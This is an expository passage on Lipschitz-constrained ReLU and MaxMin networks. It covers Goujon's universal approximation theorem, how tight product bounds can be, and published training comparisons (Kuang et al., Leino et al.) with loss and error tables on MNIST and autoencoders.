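Each small turn is the proximal map of a convex piecewise linear function φ, so it sends a point v to the u that minimises φ(u) + ½‖u − v‖². This is close to projecting onto the region above the graph of a scaled copy of φ, and that region is an intersection of half-spaces. A small network can project onto one half-space by rotating the space, clipping one coordinate and rotating back. To reach the intersection, the construction projects onto each half-space in turn, averages the result with the starting point, and repeats.

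To average two networks as αN_1(x) + (1 − α)N_2(x), the construction feeds √α x to N_1 and √(1 − α) x to N_2, with each network rescaled to match. It then combines their outputs with the same two weights. The squares of these weights add up to 1, so every matrix still has norm at most 1.

The theorem also resolves a question Anil and colleagues left open. They proved that GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output, but their proof limits the weight matrices' largest absolute row sums instead of their spectral norms. ReLU(t) is the first entry of MaxMin applied to (t, 0), and adding zeros to a layer doesn't change its spectral norm. Any ReLU network with spectral norms of at most 1 is therefore also a MaxMin network with spectral norms of at most 1, so these MaxMin networks have the same approximation power.

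#### Limits of the theorem

The proof gives no useful limit on the depth or width needed. In the example, reaching a slope of −0.99 on the negative side takes about 490 layers, while MaxMin computes |x| exactly with one hidden layer. Goujon notes that the theorem concerns only approximation, not how well such networks train. The construction relies on rotations, which preserve Euclidean length but not the largest absolute entry. When distance is measured by the largest absolute entry, there are 1-Lipschitz functions that norm-constrained ReLU networks cannot approximate.

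Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, give approximation rates using a modified product bound. Before taking norms, they leave out combinations of neurons whose weights and biases are opposites, since these neurons are never active together. For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the modified bound is 1 instead of 2. They show that ReLU networks of fixed width can approximate sufficiently smooth functions to any accuracy while the modified bound stays fixed. For a function of d inputs with smoothness s, the error falls with depth D like D^(−s/d), apart from logarithmic factors.

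### What the theorem implies for tightness

Suppose the target f preserves the distance between two inputs x and y, and a network N with a product bound of at most 1 is within ε of f at both. By the triangle inequality,

‖N(x) − N(y)‖ ≥ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ − 2ε = ‖x − y‖ − 2ε.

The network's true constant and its tightness ratio are therefore both at least 1 − 2ε/‖x − y‖. If the inputs are 1 apart and the error is at most 0.01, the ratio is at least 0.98.

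A nonlinear ReLU network can attain the bound exactly in one region, as the extremal network with one nonzero weight per layer does. Goujon's theorem shows that the function the network computes can also have almost any shape. For instance, the map (p, q) ↦ (|p|, q) folds the plane along a line and preserves the distance between any two points on the same side. A ReLU network with a bound of 1 can approximate this map as closely as we like on a disc, and it then nearly attains the bound for most pairs of points on the same side of the fold.

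The looseness for |x| is therefore not built into the function. It comes from insisting on few layers or on an exact representation.

### Training with the product bound in the objective

To test whether training can find such networks, Kuang and colleagues minimise the training loss plus a multiplier μ times the product bound. Every 200 steps they multiply μ by the ratio of the current bound to the target bound, so μ grows while the bound is above the target and shrinks while it is below.

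They compared this method with four kinds of layer that guarantee the target by construction: AOL, CPL, SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL) and sandwich layers. SLL generalises CPL by replacing the single number ‖W‖² with a separate scale for each neuron. Sandwich layers compute their weights with a formula that ensures they satisfy the LipSDP condition. The table gives the training loss on MNIST for networks with hidden layers of 100 neurons.

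| Method | Target bound 10 | Target bound 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 4.40 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.09 × 10⁻⁸ |
| AOL | 1.66 × 10⁻² | 5.51 × 10⁻⁶ |
| CPL | 3.05 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.93 × 10⁻⁷ |
| SLL | 3.95 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.35 × 10⁻⁶ |
| ReLU with penalised product bound | 3.30 × 10⁻³ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Cosine and sine with penalised product bound | 5.48 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.40 × 10⁻⁹ |

At a target of 10, the penalised ReLU network beats only AOL, and its loss is about 11 times that of CPL. At targets of 60, 77 and 100, it beats all four. The simple bound is therefore competitive only when the constraint is mild. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every target, so these differences in loss hardly affected classification.

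The last row of the table uses the activation Kuang and colleagues propose, which replaces each pre-activation t with the pair (cos t, sin t). The squared slopes, sin² t and cos² t, add to 1, so this activation preserves the length of small differences, as sorting does. It had the lowest loss at seven of the ten targets they tried.

Autoencoders are a harder test because they need to preserve distances. An autoencoder compresses an image to d numbers and reconstructs it from them. Kuang and colleagues limited the Lipschitz constant to 1 in a norm learned during training. They compared the results with principal component analysis (PCA), which gives the best affine reconstruction. The table shows the mean squared error per pixel on the training set, multiplied by 1,000.

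| d | PCA | ReLU with penalised product bound | MaxMin | Cosine and sine with penalised product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.87 | 37.87 | 37.87 | 33.37 |
| 16 | 27.29 | 28.29 | 27.29 | 22.66 |
| 32 | 17.24 | 19.09 | 17.24 | 13.28 |
| 64 | 9.29 | 10.61 | 9.28 | 7.03 |
| 128 | 4.29 | 6.02 | 4.27 | 3.38 |

The penalised ReLU network performs as well as PCA at d = 8 and worse at the other four widths, by 40% at d = 128. The gap comes from training rather than the architecture, because the same network could reproduce PCA exactly on the training images, with a product bound of 1, if its weights were orthonormal and its biases were large enough to keep every neuron active.

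The experiment does not establish how tight the penalised bound became. A search for the pairs of inputs that the ReLU autoencoders stretch most found ratios of only 0.25 to 0.51, against bounds of 0.98 to 0.99, but the search was probably weak. At d = 8 the network's error matches PCA's to four digits, and a network that closely reproduced PCA's projection would leave some differences between inputs almost unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant would be near 1 in any norm.

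*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) gives stronger evidence that training tightens the bound. Leino and colleagues give the classifier an extra class that wins whenever the margin is too small for the product bound to certify a chosen radius. The extra class is never the right answer, so training has to enlarge the margins, reduce the bound or both. They then searched the trained networks for steep slopes, and the steepest they found reached 83% of the product bound on MNIST, about 70% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. These networks used an activation that sorts pairs of values, which the team found to work better than the ReLU, so the activation probably explains part of the tightness. If the steepest slope found on CIFAR-10 were the true Lipschitz constant, certifying with it instead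 of the product bound would raise the share of test images classified correctly with a certificate from 58% to 64%.

Leino and colleagues also prove that if a classifier's local Lipschitz constants certify a finite set of inputs, there is another classifier that gives the same answers on those inputs and whose global constant certifies them too. This second classifier's score grows in proportion to the distance from the decision boundary. Together with Goujon's theorem, this means that a ReLU network can certify all those inputs with the plain product bound, because a close enough approximation of that score keeps every margin above the required size. No known method finds such a network efficiently, and it may need to be very deep.
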